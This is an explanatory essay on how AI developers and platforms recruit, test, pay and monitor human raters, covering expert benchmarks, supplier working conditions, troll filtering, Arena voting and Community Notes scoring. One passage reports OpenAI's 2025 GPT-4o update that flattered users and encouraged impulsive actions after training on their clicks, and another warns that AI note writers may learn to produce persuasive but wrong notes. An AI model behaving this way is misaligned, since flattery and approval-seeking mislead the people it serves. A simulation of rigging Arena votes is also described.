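| Test | Content | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, in 50 minutes | 90% on the first part, then an average score of 4 on the other two |
| Guidelines | 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing answers | 80% agreement with Meta, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
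| Quality | 31 questions that involve grading and ranking answers | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| Writing | Answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average score above 4 |

The quality test was demanding. Under the simple model used earlier for qualification tests, someone who agrees with Meta's team on 90% of such questions would have an 81% chance of passing, and someone who agrees on 70% would have a 2% chance. Ouyang and colleagues mention an earlier project in which researchers judging summaries agreed with one another only 73% of the time. A person who agreed with Meta's team that often would have about a 5% chance of passing. So either Meta chose questions with much clearer answers, or it turned away nearly everyone. Its account of the tests gives the pass marks but not how many people took or passed them.

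Content managers at Meta then read the raters' work and approved, corrected or rejected it. They checked that it was well spelled, fit the conversation so far and followed the prompt's instructions. These criteria suit written answers but would rarely expose a wrong choice between two answers.

Raters' agreement with a developer can also improve because the developer changes the question, so low agreement is not always the raters' fault. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a collection of judgements about harmful answers, researchers hired 70 full-time raters through a supplier, inspected their work in batches and accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of it. Over two months, agreement rose from between 60% and 70% to around 90%. Much of the rise came from changing the question. The researchers had asked whether each answer was harmful or harmless, and the raters disagreed with them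 about whether a wrong answer was therefore harmful and how a chatbot should handle subjects such as gun control. The researchers came to see these criteria as too simple, and agreement went up by about 15% when they replaced them.

### From test scores to credentials

By 2025, developers increasingly wanted raters with professional experience. Josh Dzieza explains why in *You Could Be Next*, an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine (translated into Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 2026). Chatbots trained on ordinary ratings had learned to sound clever but were still unreliable. A computer can check whether code runs, but there is no comparable test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed checklists of what good work looks like and to judge answers against them.

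OpenAI published its requirements for one such project, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on realistic tasks from 44 occupations. Each task takes an expert about seven hours. The experts who wrote the tasks needed at least four years' experience and a record of recognition or promotion, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. They had 14 years' experience on average. OpenAI then found more experts to compare the models' work with a professional's, without labels to show which was which.

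Such ratings are expensive. Each comparison took more than an hour, and OpenAI collected nine per task for each model on 220 tasks. Even at an hour each, grading a single model would take nearly 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's full-time work. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, which is far from unanimous and about the same as InstructGPT's contractors. But the experts judged much harder work and could also call a tie, so the similar rates don't show that their extra experience was wasted.

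Physicians also disagree often, even on narrow questions. In OpenAI's HealthBench, according to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote 48,562 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses about 61,000 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met one of 34 standard criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. Two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases, so kappa is only about 0.36. Disagreement was highest on whether the model should have asked for more information (30%) and also above average on emergency referrals (26%).

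*ProfBench* (2025), which tests models on consulting, finance, chemistry and physics, used 38 raters. Consultants generally needed two years at one of seven firms, such as McKinsey, or four years elsewhere. Scientists generally needed a doctorate from one of the world's top 100 universities. Candidates for the consulting work also had an interview about their experience and reasoning. An employer's name is easy to check, but it doesn't show that someone is good at judging AI answers.

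A trial of the actual work is more informative. *Xpertbench* (2026) required experts to have at least three years' practical experience, then gave them an exam in their field and a trial task with the same instructions as the real project. The trial task avoids the mismatch between test and job in the Mechanical Turk trial described earlier.

*D2VBench* (2026), which covers everyday dilemmas about values, is unusual in publishing numerical pass marks. Applicants needed a master's degree, 85 out of 100 on a theory test and a kappa above 0.75 against the researchers' answers on 50 items. After training, they had to reach 0.75 again on another 50 items. Fifty items give only a rough measure, since with two equally common labels, a score of 0.75 could reflect a true kappa anywhere from about 0.57 to 0.93. A larger problem is that, on questions about values, a strict test of agreement with an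 answer key may favour people whose values resemble those of whoever wrote it. The researchers wanted people with "no obvious value biases".

### What developers leave out

*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, describes InstructGPT's hiring at some length but finds no further information for GPT-4 and later work. Publicly documented projects such as GDPval and HealthBench mostly test finished models, and the people who supply training data may meet the same standards or quite different ones. Coyne notes that technical reports often explain choices about raters only partly or not at all, so an outsider can't tell whether a developer wanted raters to apply the developer's views or their own.

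Even the better-documented projects omit details that would help readers judge the ratings. Patwardhan and colleagues thank OpenAI's suppliers without naming them and describe the experts as "well compensated". *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that pay was above the local market rate but gives no figure. Its researchers recruited candidate teams of raters, four for one kind of task and five for another.

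Smaller research projects have been more open. The most useful example is *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), whose 46 graders had degrees in the relevant subjects and earned $35 an hour. A separate team handled recruitment and could exclude graders only for reasons unconnected with the measures under study, such as failed attention checks or low agreement with other graders. It excluded one grader. When the researchers restored that person's 14 reviews, their main result changed from 72.4% to 72.3%. Any developer could publish such a comparison without revealing its data, and it would show whether dismissals had affected the results.

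### How suppliers recruit

Mercor, a supplier based in the San Francisco area, began in 2023 as a recruitment service that used AI interviews to match engineers with technology companies. It changed its business because so many AI developers asked it to find professionals. It says that about 30,000 people a week now work through it. Scale AI says it has more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge AI advertises Supreme Court litigators and musicians with platinum records. These are the companies' own claims, which customers can check more easily than the public can.

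Dzieza describes one applicant, a writer he calls Katya, who had lost work to AI. She answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and was interviewed by Melvin, an AI with a man's voice, which asked specific questions about her CV. A few weeks later she received an offer, on condition that she sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Nobody told her which company's model she was training. Her first project was to write sample questions, ideal answers and the criteria for judging them, which other people reviewed at later stages.

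Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes the same automated video interviews, along with strict non-disclosure agreements. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, plans to increase the number of contractors "by many orders of magnitude", and human recruiters could hardly interview that many people. Other suppliers found 49 experts for *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) by combining skill tests, interviews by an AI system or a recruiter, an assessment of writing and other soft skills, and a review of past employers.

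An interview about a person's career can expose someone who knows nothing about the job they claim to have done. It is less useful for predicting whether they will read two long answers carefully and notice a dangerous sentence in one of them. To check that, a supplier needs a trial task, which takes applicants' time. Meta's first test alone took 50 minutes. If suppliers don't pay for tests, people who never get the job do most of the unpaid work, and those with other offers may not apply.

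Some researchers pay applicants for the time they spend being screened. For *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), researchers shortlisted computer scientists on Upwork, interviewed them for 90 minutes and paid them for the application form and the interview whether or not they got the job. At the advertised $30 to $40 an hour, each interview cost about $45 to $60, which is little compared with the cost of hiring the wrong person for several months.

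### What raters earn

Advertised pay varies enormously. The job board behind AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the hourly rates in suppliers' advertisements. On 4 December 2026, the typical (median) rate in four professional fields depended heavily on the supplier:

| Field | Highest-paying supplier | Lowest-paying supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
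| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Hiring in different countries probably explains part of the gap between suppliers, but the gap remains wide among jobs open to people in the United States. For law, medicine and finance together, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. In a typical category of work, the highest-paying supplier offered about four times as much as the lowest-paying. The categories are broad, so some of the better-paid jobs may require rarer skills.

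The highest offers go to specialists. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, lists hourly rates of up to $400 for a civil rights lawyer, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. It also reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, which several of the earlier experiments used. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody explains why Mercor pays poets $150 an hour.

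Research projects have often paid professionals much less. Lawyers who helped build *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal advice in Chinese and English, earned the equivalent of $25 to $40 an hour, and those who checked the AI judges' work earned $40 to $60. Yang and colleagues recruited 40 of their 51 lawyers through Snorkel AI, another supplier, and valued these lawyers' time at $125 an hour, compared with $1,000 for lawyers from a partner firm. It would be useful to know whether the more expensive lawyers judged better, because a developer could buy eight opinions at the lower rate for the price of one at the higher.

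A high hourly rate does not guarantee a good income. Lora Kelley reported in The New York Times, in an article republished by The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. If Mercor pays the same amount every day, average weekly earnings would be around $930, equal to about nine hours' work at $100 an hour or 21 hours at $45. The average may include a few people who earn a great deal and many who earn very little.

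One reason is that work can stop without warning. Katya's first project paused after two days, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. Four platforms hired and fired Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter whose essay Longreads excerpted, on seven projects between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". In Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), Tara Milutis also describes the work as precarious, even for highly qualified people who earn $150 an hour or more.

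Ending projects suddenly affects the quality of ratings as well as raters' finances. In the screening studies, a rater's early accuracy predicted later accuracy only because the same people kept working on the same job for months. When a supplier cancels a project after a few days, it loses most of what it has learned about who rates well, and raters lose the benefit of their practice. The supplier may also lose the raters with the best alternatives, who don't need to wait for its next offer of work.

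### Monitoring and time limits

Mercor pays by the hour, which should remove the incentive to rush that comes with paying per task, but time limits bring some of it back. Suppose a task takes eight hours to do properly and pays $50 an hour. With an eight-hour limit, a careful rater earns $400. If the supplier cuts the limit to three and a half hours and pays for no more than that, the same work earns $175, or less than $22 an hour. A rater who works less carefully and finishes within the limit still earns $50 an hour.

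Several raters described something similar to Dzieza. For a retail expert who wrote requests meant to defeat a model, the time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. Katya's third project resembled her first, except that she had to do harder tasks in the same time for $8 an hour less. Almost everyone Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, requirements grew while time limits and pay shrank. Suppliers replaced people who couldn't keep up.

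Software called Insightful records the working time of Mercor's contractors to the second and tracks what they do on their computers. If they stop typing for a few minutes, they get a message asking whether they have been working, and the company may not pay for time that the software classes as unproductive. Careful reading involves little typing, so a rater who thinks for five minutes before choosing can look less busy than one who clicks quickly. Rewarding activity may therefore discourage careful thought.

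Some raters respond by working without pay. Chris, a television writer, turned the software off while he read the instructions so that his recorded time would look shorter. If he passed the limit, he turned it off again and finished the task unpaid. He had noticed that colleagues who mentioned running over could be gone the next day. Hidden work also distorts the supplier's data by making tasks look easier than they are. If managers use the recorded times to set the next limit, that limit becomes tighter.

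Competition for tasks also makes raters hurry. On Katya's second project, managers announced in a group chat that new tasks would arrive in half an hour. Hundreds of people were waiting, and she compared them to piranhas. Everyone worked as fast as possible until the tasks ran out. Even a rater paid by the hour who pauses over a difficult task loses the next one to someone else.

The companies say they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and to prevent cheating. The first reason is sensible, since people who work at home by the hour can bill for time they don't work. But some of Mercor's contractors have complained of intrusive surveillance and of being "treated like cattle". Close control also raises a legal question because, as Moneywise explains, a company normally can't tell independent contractors when or how to work. Critics accuse companies of wrongly classifying workers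 as contractors.

### False credentials, extra accounts and chatbots

Besides rushing, raters can earn more by claiming a qualification they lack. In the study of recovery meetings, implausibly many paid workers claimed to be members, which suggests that people will do this even for small sums. The reward for lying is much larger when a supplier offers lawyers $300 an hour. Background checks make false claims harder, but a check at the start doesn't show who is doing the work a month later.

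A person might also open several accounts to get more tasks or to return after being dismissed. This would be especially harmful when a developer judges raters by how often they agree. If one person rates the same item from two accounts, the developer sees two people who agree perfectly, and a method such as Dawid-Skene will give both accounts' ratings more weight. Outside the suppliers, nobody knows how often professional raters do this or use false credentials.

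Using a chatbot is the method best suited to current conditions, because it saves time on almost any task. All the suppliers Dzieza examined strictly forbid it. The retail expert did it anyway once her time limit had fallen to three and a half hours. She asked two chatbots how to change her request so that they would fail, then asked another whether the result sounded like AI and had it rewrite anything that did. Suppliers' staff described removing such material as a constant battle. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts lost their jobs for using AI tools, and that the agencies involved manage more than 10,000 people.

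The best-known measurement dates from 2023, when Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarise medical abstracts. They based this on the workers' keystrokes and on a program that recognises AI-written text. Chatbots have since become far better and more widely used, which should push the figure up. But choosing between two answers takes less work than writing a summary, and professionals who have passed a background check have more to lose, so they may be less likely to use a chatbot. Public reporting on raters in 2026 describes individual cases but doesn't show how common the practice is.

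Raters' use of chatbots is a more serious problem for preference comparisons than for writing, because a click has no style that could reveal it. Monitoring software can record what happens on a rater's computer but not on the phone beside it. The usual checks don't help much either. A rater who copies a good chatbot's choices will be fairly consistent, will often agree with other raters who use the same chatbot, and will get most clear gold questions right. Such a rater could easily outscore a careful person on all three checks, and a developer might then dismiss the careful person.

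A developer that pays for human judgement usually wants an opinion that is independent of AI models, so that it can catch the mistakes the models share. If ten raters consult the same chatbot, the developer unknowingly gets roughly one opinion. Some developers deliberately use AI models to rank answers, and a good model may judge accuracy better than a tired person, but a developer can get those ratings directly for almost nothing, without paying a skilled rater.

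The raters blame suppliers for much of this. The retail expert's case supports them, because she turned to chatbots only after the time limits fell. Their explanation also makes economic sense, since a tighter limit lowers the hourly pay for honest work but not for shortcuts. But people who have broken a rule have a reason to blame the conditions, and some would probably use a chatbot even if the limit were eight hours. Suppliers also have to consider raters who would spend eight hours on a three-hour task if they could.

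### What testimony can show

Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people in the data industry, and several told him about unpaid overtime, shrinking time limits or the use of chatbots. Their accounts are good evidence that these things happen, because people on different projects described similar conditions and the companies defend the monitoring software rather than deny using it.

The interviews can't show how common the problems are. If only 1% of the 30,000 people who work through Mercor each week had such a story, that would be 300 people, far more than a journalist needs, and the article might read the same as if half of them had one. People with a grievance are more likely to answer a journalist's message than people who are content. But raters also sign strict confidentiality agreements and worry about retaliation, so most of those Dzieza quotes use false names, and others presumably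 refused to talk. Raters who use a chatbot for every item and have never been caught have the strongest reason to keep quiet.

The number of dismissals is an unreliable measure of cheating. Suppose 5% of 10,000 raters use chatbots, and a supplier's detection method catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the honest raters. It will flag 400 people who used a chatbot and 190 who didn't, so about a third of those flagged are innocent. If the supplier checks less thoroughly, dismissals fall while cheating stays the same or grows.

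A supplier could get a much better estimate by choosing raters at random, paying them to do a set of items in a supervised room without a chatbot, and comparing the results with their work on similar items at home. If it also randomly assigned time limits for the work at home, it could test the raters' explanation. If shortcuts were much rarer with longer limits, the supplier would know that its schedule had caused many of them.

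## Finding good raters among a system's own users

Instead of hiring raters, a developer can ask its system's users to rate answers. A parent who asks a chatbot about a baby's cough can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two answers. Users like this know what they wanted to find out and have a reason to read the answer. There are also many of them, their ratings cost the developer very little, and they ask the questions the system has to handle in practice.

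The first difficulty is that most users never rate anything. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 users are happy with an answer, and that 1% of the happy users and 5% of the unhappy ones rate it. The developer receives nine thumbs-up and five thumbs-down, so 36% of the ratings are negative although only 10% of users were unhappy. Some users also mislead the developer on purpose, and others sincerely reward the wrong qualities in an answer.

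### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the signals that reward the model during training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

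Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and tracked measures such as their clicks and how much they used it. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on the training because it relied partly on the same clicks, so if users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both.

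OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the clicks. Removing trolls would probably not have helped, since most users who clicked thumbs-up presumably did like the answer, though they could not always judge whether it was good for them.

Negative clicks may be more useful. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could send the answers users disliked to experts, along with a random sample of the ones users liked, and train on the experts' judgements instead of the clicks.

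### Separating helpful users from trolls

Ratings from people who mislead on purpose need a different remedy. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta tried to train a program to recognise unsafe messages using labels from a mixture of helpful users and trolls. They simulated the users and used messages whose correct labels they already knew. Each simulated user supplied about ten messages, and in most tests half of the users were trolls.

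One of their methods, which they call soft PURR, works like this:

1. Divide the messages into groups. For each group, train a classifier on the others and have it estimate how likely each message is to be unsafe.
2. Score each user's label by the probability that the classifier gives it. If a user marks a message as safe and the classifier puts the chance of that at 60%, the label scores 0.6.
3. Combine this with the user's record: trust = α × (score of this label) + (1 − α) × (average score of the user's other labels).
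4. Drop the labels with low trust and train the final classifier on the rest.

If α is 0.5, a label that scores 0.6 gets a trust of 0.75 when the user's other labels average 0.9, but only 0.45 when they average 0.3.

The researchers also tried simpler methods: dropping every label that the classifier disagreed with, dropping every user with too many such labels, and doing both. The table shows the final classifier's error rate, which would be 50% with guessing.

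| Method | No trolls | Trolls who reverse most labels | Trolls who mostly label at random | Trolls who mark everything safe | Trolls who send only subtly unsafe messages and mark them safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 8% | 20% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 38% |
| Drop both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 28% |
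| Soft PURR | 4% | 15% | 9% | 17% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of bad labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record clearly helped, but dropping whole users was too crude because most trolls also gave some correct labels. Dropping both suspect users and individual suspect labels was the best filter overall, though it threw away a lot of good data. Against trolls who reversed most labels, it caught 83% of the bad labels, but only 54% of the labels it removed were bad. A developer with millions of ratings can accept that loss, but it is too large for one that depends on a few expert users.

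All the filters in the table made the results in the last column worse. Almost nobody in that data had labelled a subtly unsafe message correctly, so the classifiers learned the trolls' labels for such messages and then treated the trolls as reliable. Like the Dawid-Skene method, these filters need honest raters to outweigh the others on each kind of item, not just overall.

Ju and colleagues also tested soft PURR on 527 messages that members of the public had sent to BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot. It was better at finding the bad messages than a method that judged each message separately. But these users had not rated anything, so the test shows only that people who send one rude or nonsensical message tend to send more. Whether a user is polite does not determine whether their ratings are honest.

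### Open voting and vetted researchers

Later systems also judge voters by their whole record. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where anyone can enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The votes produce a widely followed ranking of models, so companies have a reason to influence the voting.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, describe Arena's filter for suspicious voters, which they adopted for their own site. For each vote, the filter looks at earlier votes on the same two models and calculates

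p = (number of earlier votes at least as favourable to the second model + 1) / (number of earlier votes + 1)

It then adds up −2 ln p over all the user's votes and flags the user if the total exceeds a limit at any of five randomly chosen points. Suppose 9 out of 99 earlier voters preferred the second model. Another vote for it has a p of 0.1 and adds 4.6 to the total, while a vote for the first model adds nothing. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the limit is 23.2 after five votes and 26.2 after six. A user who always votes for the unpopular model reaches 23.0 after five votes and 27.6 after six, so the filter could flag them at the sixth.

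This method detects persistent opposition to the majority much better than carelessness. When two models are equally popular, random clicks look like everyone else's votes. But an expert who keeps noticing a flaw that most voters miss could look like a manipulator.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested several strategies in a simulation using about 1.7 million past votes, and found that manipulators could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes if they also voted on comparisons that didn't include it. Those votes can help by pulling down a close rival, for instance. The more obvious strategy, identifying the model's answers and always voting for them, is slow because the site had more than 190 models and only about 1% of comparisons involved any particular one. The simulation doesn't show how often anyone has rigged votes on the real site.

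SciArena, where people ask questions about scientific literature, began with vetted raters instead. Its first 102 researchers each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and took an hour of training. On a sample of 400 comparisons, a second researcher from a similar field agreed with the first 82% of the time. When researchers repeated their own comparisons at least two weeks later, they gave the same verdict 94% of the time.

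The second figure affects how many repeated items a self-consistency check needs. In the small study described earlier, people repeated only 68% of their choices, so a check would need a very large number. If SciArena's researchers were taking full care, their 94% implies that about 120 repeated items would be enough to distinguish 80% care from full care. This is approximate because the formula is for two options and SciArena also allowed ties, but experts judging answers in their own field do seem to have fairly settled opinions.

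SciArena later accepted votes from the public, using Arena's filter. Three of its authors reviewed 150 of these votes and felt able to judge 133. Of those, they considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong. With this sample size, the share of wrong votes could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The reviewers also knew how each person had voted, and justifying a known vote is easier than reaching the same verdict independently.

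Citations provide the best evidence that SciArena's voters are more discerning. On Search Arena, a similar site for the general public, answers with more citations tended to win, and irrelevant citations helped almost as much as ones that supported the text. On SciArena, supporting citations helped an answer and irrelevant ones hurt it. Length also had less influence than on Arena (a coefficient of 0.14, compared with 0.25). Part of the difference may come from the design, because SciArena removes formatting and gives both models the same papers to work from. Nobody has had both groups of voters judge the same answers.

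### How Community Notes scores its raters

Community Notes, on the social network X, has a more elaborate system for judging raters. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X publishes the ratings and the scoring program, so outsiders can study both.

The program favours notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the core formula, in which each rating is a number from 0 to 1:

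rating ≈ μ + h + i + f × g

In this formula, μ is the general level of ratings, h is how generous the rater is, f is the rater's viewpoint and g is the note's slant. The program works these out from the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. The remaining term, i, is the note's helpfulness, and X shows the note to everyone if i is at least 0.4.

Suppose four-fifths of raters have a viewpoint of +1 and the rest −1, and that μ + h is 0.2 for everyone. If 95% of the larger group and 15% of the smaller one find a note helpful, it has the support of 79% of raters. But i is the average for the two groups minus 0.2, which is only 0.35, so the note stays hidden. A note that 70% of each group finds helpful scores 0.5 and appears, despite having less support overall. (The real program also pulls scores towards zero when there are few ratings.)

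A developer could use the same approach to find AI answers that suit people with opposing values. It would not correct mistakes that both sides make, such as approving of honey for babies, because their shared approval would count toward i.

The program also scores the raters. According to a 2024 version of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a rater's score is

(s − 10h) / t

where t is the number of ratings that count towards the score, s is how many of those matched the note's eventual status, and h is now the number of abusive notes the rater called helpful. Only ratings made before a note received its status count, which prevents people from copying a known result. The program calculates notes' scores once, drops raters who score below 0.66, and calculates again. A rater with 24 matches out of 30 scores 0.8 and stays in, but would fall to 0.47 by approving a single abusive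 note.

The pass mark screens newcomers poorly, because they need ten ratings in total but only one that counts towards the score. If notes were equally likely to turn out helpful or unhelpful, someone who rated by flipping a coin would pass half the time with one or three counted ratings, and about 5% of the time with 30.

Under rules that Twitter (now X) introduced in 2022, new Community Notes members earn the right to write notes by rating well. They start with a Rating Impact of zero and can write once they reach five. They gain points when their ratings match a note's eventual status and lose points when they don't. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* quotes the company as saying that this raised the quality of notes so much that it extended the rule to existing members. The quoted statement gives no figures, and the rule might have worked by keeping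 out poor writers, teaching people what a good note looks like, or both.

### Signs of conformity

Rewarding raters for matching the final result can also teach them to predict it. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after October 2022, soon after the rule took effect. The share of raters whose viewpoint put them in the minority fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note suited their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Minority raters also moved away from controversial topics. The share of their ratings on these topics was about 7.5 percentage points lower than if they had followed the same trend as other raters.

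The researchers interpret this as strategic conformity, which fits their model of people balancing their own opinion against the penalty for disagreeing. But the timing makes it hard to be sure. X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, and in November 2022 it began showing notes directly beneath posts. Both changes affected every rater, so there was no comparison group.

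Their proposed remedy gives more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable once the program accounts for their viewpoint and generosity, so a consistent rater in the minority keeps their influence. In tests on past data, this reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by about 6%. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) suggest a related change that would measure how closely each rater's choices follow the quality of notes.

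Alimohammadi and colleagues' method is fairer to minorities but doesn't fully separate skill from agreement. It measures a rater's predictability against i, which comes from everyone's ratings, so a rater who alone spots an error in a note still looks unreliable. Predicting ratings more accurately also doesn't necessarily help identify accurate notes.

### AI writers that learn from the ratings

Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, while people still do all the rating. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) had suggested using the ratings to train AI note writers. A reward model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft, then combine the predictions into an expected helpfulness score to use as the reward. The paper warned that this could produce notes that are persuasive but wrong.

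*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest AI writer now in use, built by the Community Notes team. One of its two writing models had extra training on Community Notes data. Other programs, trained on past outcomes, choose which posts to write about, select the best drafts and delete notes that are doing badly. In June 2026, this writer produced 52% of the notes that raters found helpful while using 22% of all ratings.

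Outside analysts also find that AI notes do well. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that 18.0% of AI notes reached helpful status in the seven months to March 2026, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that received a verdict either way, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were rated helpful. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested a single AI writer, which had a higher success rate than about 85% of human writers.

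These results show that AI writers are good at producing notes that raters approve of, which is what their training rewards. The notes may also be more accurate, but the ratings can't establish that. Every AI note in R Street's data cited a web source, and people tend to like even irrelevant citations. X checks that nearly all of a new AI writer's links work, but a working link may not support the note.

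In an independent check cited by Miller and colleagues, Allen and colleagues examined some earlier notes about COVID-19 and vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. Repeating that study with recent AI notes would show whether accuracy has kept up with approval.

### Rewards other than wages

These systems all reward raters mainly with status, feedback, free access or influence rather than wages. There is little evidence that these rewards attract skilled raters.

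OpenAssistant, a 2023 project, used status to motivate volunteers. More than 13,500 people wrote and rated chatbot conversations, producing 161,443 messages and 461,292 ratings that anyone could use to train a model. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's points, levels and leaderboards. Harder tasks earned more points, and writers gained extra points if others later ranked their answers highly. Moderators also had a "Trollboard" listing the users with the most complaints and negative ratings.

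Delaying some of the points was a sensible way to reward quality as well as quantity. It suits written answers better than rankings, because the obvious way to score a ranking is by its agreement with other people's rankings. A small number of enthusiasts contributed a large share of the data. Among 270 survey respondents, 89.1% were men and the median age was 26. The project attracted activity, but without a comparison group that had no points, there is no way to tell whether the points attracted better raters or just encouraged the keenest people to do more.

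Community Notes raters seldom learn whether their ratings were accurate, because most notes never get enough agreement to receive a verdict. ISD-US's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) argues that contributors rarely see any effect from their work and recommends achievement levels and personal statistics. This is a reasonable suggestion, but the results depend on how the scores and rankings are designed. On Quizz, some of them kept weak users participating or discouraged good ones.

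Free access attracts people with real questions. Four researchers who tried SciArena rated their likelihood of continuing to use it between 7 and 9 out of 10. But users receive the answers before they vote, so they get the same reward whether or not they vote carefully.

Influence is easier to tie to quality. X lets an AI writer publish 50 notes a day if its success rate, after subtracting notes rated unhelpful, is 10%, and 500 if it is 20%. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied notes that an AI drafts and volunteers help revise. Suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim improved the notes most, particularly when they came from more active contributors. This suggests, indirectly, that the more active contributors were also more skilled, perhaps because practice helps or because people whose suggestions work are more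 likely to stay.

Giving users influence also attracts people who want to abuse it. Columbia Journalism Review found users organising on Telegram to rate helpful notes down until they disappeared from public view.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Minority raters who move towards the majority may be hiding their opinions or correcting a bias. Their ratings would look the same either way, so neither Alimohammadi and colleagues' data nor more data of the same kind can show which is happening. X could learn more by hiding Rating Impact from a random half of new members and asking experts to check the notes on which the two halves disagreed. The experts would also need to check notes that never appeared, since a system can seem accurate while suppressing many correct notes.

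Gold questions are harder to use with a live system's users than with hired raters. A developer can't give a worried parent an answer that recommends honey for a baby to test whether the parent notices the error. The developer could put such questions in an optional quiz, but the users who take it may differ from those who click thumbs-up.

Sometimes the right answer becomes clear later. A chatbot that advised a parent about a baby's cough could ask a week later how the baby was and whether the advice had helped. But most babies with a cough get better whatever their parents do, so even bad advice would usually get a good review.
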